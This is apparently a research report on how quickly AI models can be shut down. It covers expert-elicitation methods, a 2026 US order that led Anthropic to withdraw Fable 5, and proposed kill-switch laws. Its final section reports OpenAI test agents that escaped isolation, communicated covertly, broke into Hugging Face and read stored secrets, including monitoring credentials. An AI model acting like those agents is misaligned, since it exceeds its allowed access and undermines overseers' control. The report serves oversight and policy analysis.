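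In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi, a method of surveying experts anonymously over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. The anonymity would help if the experts work for the company whose response time is being estimated and do not want their manager to know what they said.

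The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a facilitator asks a group of experts what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion. The method suits problems where nobody knows the whole process. For example, a developer's engineer may know how to revoke keys but not how a cloud provider handles the request. The method depends heavily on the facilitator, who must stop one confident person from deciding the group's answer.

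Anca Hanea and colleagues described the IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) in 2017. It keeps the discussion but lets experts disagree at the end, so an engineer who still expects a long delay does not have to change their estimate.

Unlike the Classical Model, these three protocols don't require a check on whether the experts' ranges usually contain the truth. The health-care guidance reports a lack of empirical evidence for almost every choice of method it reviewed, so an agency may reasonably choose among the three based on cost, anonymity and the quality of the available facilitator.

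### How the Classical Model scores experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the Classical Model with colleagues in the 1980s. Experts answer the questions the analyst is studying, along with seed questions whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) call the model a key decision-support procedure during the 1995–2018 eruption on the island of Montserrat.

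For each seed question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of N true values that actually fall in each interval. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the test statistic

R = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

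An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, R approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that an expert whose probabilities are right would do at least this badly by luck. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the answers fit the expert's probabilities better.

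In an invented example, an engineer and a manager answer ten seed questions about how long past outages and withdrawals lasted.

| Number of true values | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Engineer | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Manager | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The engineer's R is 0.89 and her calibration score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions in this format. The manager's R is 12.3 and his score is 0.006. Four of the ten events lasted longer than the time he gave them only a 5% chance of exceeding.

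The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that holds every expert's quantiles and the true value, then extends it by, typically, 10% at each end. If rᵢ is the share of this range that falls in an expert's interval i, the score for that question is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

Suppose the engineer's quantiles for one outage are 1, 4 and 32 hours, the manager's are 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the outage lasted 64 hours. On a logarithmic scale, which suits times, the extended range runs from about 0.66 to 97 hours. The engineer scores 0.15 and the manager 0.87. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions. For simplicity, this example uses 0.15 and 0.87 as those averages.

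Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, but is zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The product is 0.126 for the engineer and 0.0055 for the manager. With no cut-off, the engineer gets 96% of the weight and the manager gets 4%, even though his answers are almost six times as informative. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the highest product. This often leaves experts like the manager with no weight.

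Suppose the engineer again gives quantiles of 1, 4 and 32 hours, and the manager 2, 4 and 8 hours, this time for the withdrawal the agency cares about. The engineer's distribution implies a 65% chance that the withdrawal takes no more than eight hours, and the manager's implies 95%. The combined chance is 80% with equal weights and 66% with the performance weights.

Cooke designed the scoring rule so that, in the long run, experts maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. This discourages dishonest answers to the seed questions, but not to the main question. An employee could answer honestly about other companies' outages, earn a high weight, and then give a flattering estimate for her own employer.

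With only ten questions, one result can also change a score substantially. If one more event had exceeded the engineer's 95% quantile, instead of falling between her median and that quantile, her calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Rongen (2024), in *Evidence-Based Expert Judgment in Flood Risk*, compared four alternatives to the chi-square score and found none clearly better than the rest. Measures with a smaller penalty for overconfidence spread the weight over more of the panel. He also recommended asking for more than three quantiles, because neither of the two curves he fitted through the experts' answers represented their views adequately.

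### Do performance weights improve the answer?

Individual experts are inaccurate often enough to justify some kind of check. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015 were statistically accurate. Rongen describes overconfidence as the most common bias in such studies.

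*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) is the main test of the weighting and uses the same 33 studies. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When the same questions were used to set the weights and test the result, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study. That comparison favors performance weights, so Colson and Cooke also split each study's seed questions in every possible way, using one part to set the weights and the other to test them.

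When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about 0.001. The gain came from narrower distributions, which were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted distributions were less well calibrated, with a calibration score about 75% of that for equal weighting.

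That is a drawback for a shutdown, because the agency will have to deal with the cases that run over. It may therefore prefer a range of 2 to 60 hours that usually contains the true time to a range of 3 to 20 hours that contains it less often. It can calculate both combinations and check whether its plan would still work under the longer one.

Critics had earlier found less support for the method. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time from 14 studies, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of the studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reviews several such tests, which began after the data from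 the older studies became public in 2008.

Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, because each removal shifts weight away from the experts who did best on the question used for the test. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve the same weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the new combination gives the missing tail only a 32% chance.

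This is a good objection to the critics' test, but Colson and Cooke's own test has weaknesses too. When a study has ten seed questions, an 80% split leaves only two to test on. They proposed the 80% rule in the same paper that reported the result, and on the older index, which covers splits of every size, performance weights won in 23 studies instead of 26. Cooke also invented the method. Still, with 40 earlier studies added, performance weights won in 54 of 73 studies on the older index, which is hard to attribute to chance.

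Colson and Cooke give firmer advice on how to average. Many analysts average the experts' quantiles, taking the mean of all the 5% answers, then of all the medians, and so on. This is easy, and common in IDEA studies, but it makes the result overconfident. In 18 of the 33 studies, the averaged quantiles failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level. Averaging the probabilities themselves, as in the 80% and 66% above, avoids much of this overconfidence because the combined range stays wide when experts disagree.

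Experts can also score well on seed questions without knowing enough to answer the real ones. In Rongen's work on Dutch river dikes, the experts with the best scores didn't have the technical knowledge to estimate every way a particular dike section could fail. Similarly, an engineer who judges outages very well may know nothing about the contract that lets a cloud provider keep a model running for another week.

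### People's predictions of their own completion times

Staff asked how long their own work would take may also be too optimistic. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested it in five studies with university students.

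The first study asked 37 students when they would hand in their final-year theses. Those who finished had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Their average prediction for the case where everything went as badly as possible was 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case prediction. The averages leave out four students who had not finished when the records ended.

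The students' predictions were still useful for ranking, because students who expected to take longer usually did. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77. Multiplying every prediction by 1.6 would have removed the average error and kept the order. An analyst could correct a company's estimates in the same way if the company had a record of earlier predictions and actual times, from drills, for example.

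In the second study, students put the chance of finishing their academic projects on time at 74%, but 37% did so. The third study recorded students thinking aloud. About 71% of their remarks were about plans for getting the work done, 7% were about past experience, mostly successes, and only 3% were about what might get in the way.

In the fourth study, 123 students predicted when they would finish a one-hour computer exercise, with a deadline of one or two weeks.

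| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled similar tasks | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled similar tasks and described how this one could go the same way | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

The bias disappeared only when students had to connect past cases to the task in front of them, not when they simply recalled those cases. Even then, individual predictions were no more accurate, because overestimates now balanced underestimates. Removing the bias is still useful to an agency deciding how long to keep an emergency team on call.

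The fifth study asked other students to predict how long the people in the first row of the table would take. These students were too pessimistic, predicting 8.5 days. This suggests asking a cloud provider's staff how quickly the developer would respond, and the developer's staff how quickly the provider would, then closely examining any gap between the outside and inside estimates.

None of the five studies involved an emergency, a team or a professional. But Buehler and colleagues cite research from 1970 in which professional engineers consistently expected equipment overhauls in power stations to end sooner than they did. A later paper, *Backward planning*, lists similar findings for personal, academic and work tasks. An engineer responding to an emergency can drop everything else, which the students could not do, so the size of the students' error probably does not apply to emergencies,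 though engineers may well share the students' habit of imagining that a plan will go smoothly.

Splitting a task into parts is a popular way to reduce bias in time estimates. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people who first listed a task's components gave longer and less biased estimates. An account from Colby College recommends the same for homework, and adds that people think of more setbacks when they picture somebody else doing the task. Listing every provider, key and contract should remind an engineer of work she would otherwise forget.

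Combining estimates of the parts can also give a wrong answer. Rongen's experts gave credible answers when he asked at what river flow at least one dike in the system would fail. But when he calculated the system's failure probability from their estimates for single sections, the result was not credible, because small errors in those estimates had accumulated. For a shutdown, it is safer to ask experts how long each stage and the whole process will take, and to go back to them if the stage times are inconsistent with the total.

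### Writing the question

"How fast would a lab shut down a dangerous model?" is a bad question because two experts could both answer "a day" and mean different things. One may imagine a chatbot that insults customers, and the other a system that is copying itself. They may also be timing different intervals, since the question doesn't specify a start or end event. The question also assumes that the lab does shut the model down.

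A repaired version might read:

> At 03:00 on a Sunday, the on-call engineer at Developer X receives a written instruction from the chief executive to withdraw Model M from all outside customers. Staff have confirmed that an agent running on M broke into another company's servers. Assume the company has decided to comply and no court intervenes. (1) What is the chance that some customer can still use M through an authorised service 30 days later? (2) If the withdrawal succeeds within 30 days, how many hours pass between the engineer's receipt of the instruction and the last successful customer request, on X's own service or any cloud provider's? Give your 5% quantile, then your 95% quantile, then your median. (3) Which parts of this question are outside your expertise?

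The first part covers the chance that the response never ends. Changing the time the instruction arrives can also help show what causes the delay. If the median falls from nine hours to two when the instruction arrives at 11:00 on a Tuesday, most of the delay is in reaching people, and a better night rota would help more than better software.

The third part is there because experts have asked for it. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, an elicitation on two flame retardants, participants wanted an "I don't know" box, which they considered very different from "very low confidence". They also warned that misread questions might have affected the answers.

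Seed questions also need precise wording. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers stayed down for days. "How long did the CrowdStrike incident last?" would be useless as a seed question because it could refer to either period, whereas "How many minutes after releasing the update did CrowdStrike withdraw it?" has one answer. Microsoft's withdrawal of the chatbot Tay could be the basis for another seed question.

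Questions about famous incidents partly test memory, so less familiar events are better. An analyst can use outages from AI companies' public status pages, the time a cloud provider took to retire an old model version, or the result of a drill planned for next month. Outages alone would make a poor set because everybody wants to end an outage, whereas a shutdown takes a working product away from paying customers, some of whom will ask for a delay. The set should include as many real product withdrawals as the analyst can find, even if their dates take more work to establish.

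### Language models as experts

Experts on AI incidents are scarce and expensive, so researchers have tried asking language models the questions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that simulated experts might supplement or replace human ones, but that calibrating them against known truths is a key unresolved challenge.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 400 questions about personality, health and the labour market, such as what share of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Each model gave an estimate and a 95% range. The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. Larger models were more accurate, but extra reasoning did not consistently help.

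A statistical correction called conformal prediction brought most of the ranges close to 95% coverage. It takes some questions with known answers, divides each error by the width of the range the model gave, and finds the factor by which the ranges must widen to cover 95% of those errors. It then widens the remaining ranges by the same factor. But the questions with known answers have to resemble the new question, and Hobor and colleagues consider fewer than 15 too few, while there are not yet 15 well-documented shutdown orders to AI companies.

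Lorenz and Fritz got better results with single-number estimates. They gave one language model five expert personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and asked this panel to predict how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The two strongest models had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The ranges were again poor, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases. The personas also added little variety, so the panel was far from equivalent to five experts. Before any feedback, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8.

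The models in both tests date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Neither test covered how long organisations take to act. For now, language models are more useful for testing the questions than for answering them. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a human study of ransomware, the models' estimates of the average ransom were far too low. Four of the five personas had multiplied the briefing's average payment of $550,000 by its 30% chance that a victim pays, but the question was about the average among victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's answers were within 6% of the human experts' median.

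## Shutdown orders to AI companies

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers that evening, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model. Analysts could base several seed questions on this case, because officials, Anthropic and one customer who used a script have together given times for most of the stages.

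### From a phone call to a withdrawn model

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and only selected organisations could use it. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found what they thought was a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government, according to a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. The report does not give the date of that first warning.

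Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cover the government's side of what followed. The later times come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and a blog post of the same title by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

| Eastern time | Event | Stage |
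|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | Amazon calls officials about the jailbreak | A warning reaches the government |
| Friday morning | Senior officials meet | The government confirms and decides |
| About noon | Officials ask for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | The government seeks a voluntary withdrawal |
| 1:00 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down | The government seeks a voluntary withdrawal |
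| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | The government passes on its order |
| 9:01 pm or earlier | Anthropic announces that it is complying | The company decides |
| 9:57:59 pm | Willison's last request to Fable 5 succeeds | The company carries out the order |
| 9:59:00 pm | Willison's next request fails | The company carries out the order |

Officials went from a warning to a signed order within about a day, but they had a head start. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report carried by The Spokesman-Review, describes a quarrel some weeks earlier over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that about 50 more already had access, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. Senior officials then began to consider export controls, which the Defense Department, the CIA and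 the National Security Agency favoured. So when Amazon called, the government already had a measure in mind and knew who supported it. Officials who had to choose a measure from scratch would probably need longer.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had been issued without an interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Officials also confirmed Amazon's findings quickly. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked the findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

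Anthropic thought the government had confirmed the wrong thing. In its statement, the company describes the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and says this turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, agreed that the government had overreacted. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the government saved time at the confirmation stage by acting on a false alarm, and its speed is a poor guide to cases where officials check more carefully.

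### The 90-minute deadline

Reports differ on what the 90-minute deadline applied to. Axios' source at Anthropic says it started with the 1 pm phone call, so it expired at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before any written order existed. Fortune (2026) also places the deadline before the export controls. The Financial Times report could mean that the deadline was part of the order itself, in which case it would have expired at 6:51 pm. None of these reports mentions an extension.

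Anthropic either let an informal deadline pass and then obeyed a legal order the same evening, or obeyed the order about three hours late. The first reading has better support and also fits the White House's account. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic* reports that, in this account, export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading.

The two sides differ on how long officials pleaded with Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that the pleading took up hours of early Friday, while a person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and reached him by phone within 75 minutes. In either account, officials spent at least four hours asking for a withdrawal without getting one. After they sent the letter, which carried financial and civil penalties according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic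 withdrew the models in under five hours. The company, the models and the evidence were the same in both cases, so the letter's legal force probably made the difference. Estimates of how fast a company responds to the government therefore need to distinguish requests from orders.

### What Willison's log can show

Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. His last successful request came 4 hours 37 minutes after Anthropic received the letter, and the first failure came a minute later. If response time is measured to the last successful request by anyone, this is a lower bound, because other users' requests may have succeeded later. Axios reports that users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm, so many other customers were probably cut off around the same time.

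The log covers one account's access to one model through Anthropic's own API. Customers who used Fable 5 through a cloud provider may have kept access for longer. Anthropic's staff may have too, though some were foreign nationals covered by the order. Willison did not test Mythos 5, which had different users.

His post helps divide the company's response time into two stages. At 9:01 pm he had already read Anthropic's announcement and could still use Fable 5. Anthropic took at most 3 hours 40 minutes to decide and announce its decision, and its engineers took at least another 57 minutes to cut him off. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that second stage was technical work and how much was notice to customers. The error message he received recommended an older model, Opus 4.8, and linked to the announcement, so someone had prepared a replacement.

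The circumstances favoured a quick response. The letter reached Anthropic in San Francisco at 2:21 pm local time on a Friday, when most of its staff would be at work, and officials had told the company more than four hours earlier what they wanted. An order that arrived unannounced at 3 am on a Sunday could easily take longer to carry out. On the other hand, Anthropic did not believe its model was dangerous, and a company that did might have moved faster.

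### Why everyone lost access

The order concerned only foreign nationals. Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The order therefore covered foreign nationals in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

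Anthropic could already block users by country, but this order required it to know their citizenship. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains why that is hard. Much of the traffic comes from other companies' software, which sends requests on behalf of its users. Suppose an American bank has built Fable 5 into a tool that 3,000 employees use. Anthropic sees requests from the bank's account but can't tell which ones came from Canadian employees. To separate them, it would have to ask the bank to check every employee's nationality and then rebuild its tool, neither of which was necessary to switch the model off for everyone.

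The order covered only some users but led to a shutdown for everyone, probably faster than Anthropic could have separated the users it covered from the rest. Orders that officials intend to be mild can have the same effect. If a regulator restricts a model for one group of users and the developer cannot identify them, the developer must either spend days building a filter or withdraw the model entirely.

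Companies that resell access also had to act. Vercel runs AI Gateway, which passes its customers' requests to models from many developers. Vercel announced that it had suspended Fable 5 for all users and did not know if or when the model would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. A gateway that only forwards requests can't serve a model once its developer cuts off access, so the gateway's notice may come afterward and add nothing to the response time. A cloud provider that runs the model on its own machines has to switch it off itself. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether any provider was still sending their requests to the suspended models through a managed service or secondary platform, which suggests that the firm did not assume all access had ended.

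### Eighteen days to restore access

Restoring access took almost a hundred times as long as withdrawing it. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, but left Fable 5 restricted. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of organisations at over 100. A letter of 30 June withdrew the remaining controls, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic's own services offered Fable 5 again from 1 July. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms waited a little longer.

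In exchange, Anthropic added safeguards that send some cybersecurity questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, and it agreed to let federal authorities test new models before release. On the night of the order, an administration official had told Axios that the restrictions might last a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The forecast was fairly accurate, but the official had some control over the outcome.

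A slow return to service affects how quickly a company responds to the next warning, because executives will take the delay into account. A company may switch off a product as a precaution if it expects to lose it for two hours while engineers check a report, but if it expects to lose it for 18 days, it has good reason to argue first, as Amodei did over three phone calls.

### An order that nobody contested

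Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but was complying. The case can therefore help estimate how long a shutdown takes once a company has decided to obey, but it provides very little evidence about how likely a company is to obey, or how long a shutdown would take if the company went to court first.

There were grounds for challenging the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that it is legally unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when someone abroad types a question and receives an answer. The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before applied such controls to AI models or to providing access to them. Within a week, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export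 Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick, raised questions about this use of the power.

When the order arrived, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in federal court over a "supply chain risk" label (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), so its compliance on 12 June does not imply a policy of never contesting orders. It had other reasons to comply that week: it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, it hoped to clear up what it called a misunderstanding within days, and the letter threatened penalties. A company with no share sale ahead and facing a longer suspension might choose differently. An analyst who records June as a case of one company obeying one order should also record those conditions.

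The US government intervened again within weeks, this time before a launch. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. Such a review makes it less likely that officials will need to stop a model with millions of users, but it doesn't show how quickly they could do so.

### California's proposal

The June order relied on an export law, and lawmakers have since proposed powers meant for AI. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state agencies to recommend how California could require a kill switch, two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required one (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in November.

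The proposal would let officials halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of it, according to UA.News. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. According to CalMatters, the power would apply only if a company refused to contain the system itself. If the eventual law includes this condition, officials would have to ask the company to act before issuing an order, and delays like the hours they spent asking Anthropic on 12 June would become a regular part of the procedure.

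A shutdown order would bind at once, so a law-abiding developer could not keep the model running while it prepared a legal challenge. A challenge would therefore delay the shutdown less than if the order took effect later.

The requirement to use the least restrictive measure can slow an order down. An official who can only order a full shutdown just has to decide whether to do so, but one who must find the mildest sufficient measure has to understand how the system is built, what would contain it and who uses it. The events in June showed that restricting some users can be harder than restricting all of them. The rule is still sensible, because officials may hesitate much longer over an order that would shut down hospitals' software along with the dangerous agent.

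Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Random Lengths News, which reprinted the governor's announcement, says the procedures would need verification. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order, and if its investigators recorded when each stage began and ended, analysts would have far better data than one programmer's script provides.

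None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with it to create "real shutdown authority".

### Federal bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), DHS could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies would have to keep the ability to carry out such an order, and would face fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

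The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. A system at that threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine is roughly 15 times what the company would gain by keeping it running. Revenue exceeds the fine only when a system earns more than $7.3 billion a year. The largest developers may have such systems, and the fine would deter them less.

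The thresholds may also miss new models. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Commerce acted, so unless the bill counts revenue from earlier versions, the model would have had no earnings for the previous year and DHS could not have used the power. The bill also excludes incidents that arise in structured testing, and the attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

In November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu wanted a vote before the end of the year. Two other proposals could affect California's plans. Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have stopped states from adding their own incident reporting and audit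 requirements, which could deprive state officials of the warnings that a shutdown order depends on. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline that would instead keep state laws that offer stronger protections. A week later, Broadband Breakfast noted that no bill text had followed.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may still act faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Crowell & Moring (2026) expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). President Trump's executive order on AI rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

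### The European Commission's existing power

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not have used this power in June, because it could only enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. When the American order cut off Europeans, the Commission said it was assessing the implications.

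The procedure is better suited to disputes than to emergencies. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Article 93 sets no time limit for these steps. The Commission could in principle move quickly because the dialogue is optional, but a provider that wants more time has an incentive to prolong it.

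Two features might speed up the provider's part. First, developers already block users by country, which is much easier than sorting them by citizenship, so a provider can withdraw a model from the European market without stopping it elsewhere. This also limits what a withdrawal can achieve, since a dangerous agent running in Virginia can attack a server in Lyon. Second, the fine can be very large, up to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, although unlike the American bill's daily penalty it doesn't necessarily grow with each day of delay.

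| Power | Status on 1 December 2026 | Stages it would shorten | Stages it would lengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Available, and used in June | Government's decision, since no interagency review is required | Carrying out, if the company tries to separate users by nationality |
| California's emergency order | Needs legislation | Company's decision, since the order binds at once; carrying out, through tested procedures | Confirmation, through the high standard of evidence; government's decision, through the search for the mildest measure |
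| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Company's decision, through daily fines; carrying out, through the duty to keep a shutdown ability | Government's decision, through consultation |
| Article 93 of the EU's AI Act | In force | Carrying out, since companies can block by country | Government's decision, if there is a structured dialogue |

Tested shutdown procedures are the most popular of these ideas, but on 12 June they could have saved only part of the 4 hours 37 minutes between the letter and Willison's last successful request. They would not have shortened the delay before the letter. Amazon's warning had reached the government the evening before, and officials then spent most of a day deciding what to do and trying to persuade Anthropic to act voluntarily.

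## How long AI companies took to act on incident warnings in 2026

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June because the US government ordered it to, but in the AI incidents that companies disclosed that summer, they mostly had to notice the problem themselves and decide what to stop. The best documented of these incidents is the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents whose cyberattack skills OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the times of many events to the minute. An analyst could correctly put the company's response time anywhere from five and a half hours to nine weeks, depending on which events they measure between.

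### Four warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep them off the open internet and isolated from one another. Agents in earlier training runs had already got around both restrictions in May. OpenAI says that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Agents continued to do both in June.

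The second warning was an automatic alert on 27 June. Responders traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

The third warning came late on 4 July, when the agents' activity took down an internal software service. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, found that an intruder had taken administrator control of the service, and had a rebuilt version online by 01:16. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. The leaders handling the incident had not realized that the agents were communicating with each other, although the team had seen this happen in May. The May warning had reached the company, but nobody passed it on to the people who could act.

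The fourth warning was an alert at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, more than a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

OpenAI staff responded to the alert of 27 June by deciding to let the run continue, so it would be misleading to say that the company took 22 days to respond. An analyst should count that alert as a "no" when estimating whether a company stops a system, and leave it out when estimating how long stopping takes. The July outage is harder to classify because the company interrupted its tests for a day or two, repaired the service and started again. Four warnings at one company can't give a reliable rate. Still, rebuilding the service on 5 July and beginning to stop runs on 19 July each took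 responders less than six hours, so most of the delay seems to have come from not recognising the danger or deciding not to stop.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. A similar alert would now stop the run unless staff could show that it was harmless, provided that somebody had classed the alert as severe. The 30 minutes is OpenAI's own target, so response times from drills would be better evidence of how quickly it acts.

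OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may be slower to detect new kinds of behaviour.

### Twenty-seven response times for one incident

The table gives the delay in days between each pair of start and end events. Each delay is the difference between two calendar dates, except where OpenAI gives the times of both events.

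| Clock starts | First runs stopped, 19 July | Model family reported shut down, 23 July | Training and use of main model stopped, 25 July | Last known version stopped, 29 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff see forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 54 | 58 | 60 | 64 |
| Monitoring alert, 27 June | 22 | 26 | 28 | 32 |
| Security incident opened, 5 July | 14 | 18 | 20 | 24 |
| First break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 | 12 | 14 | 18 |
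| Hugging Face's public disclosure, 16 July | 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
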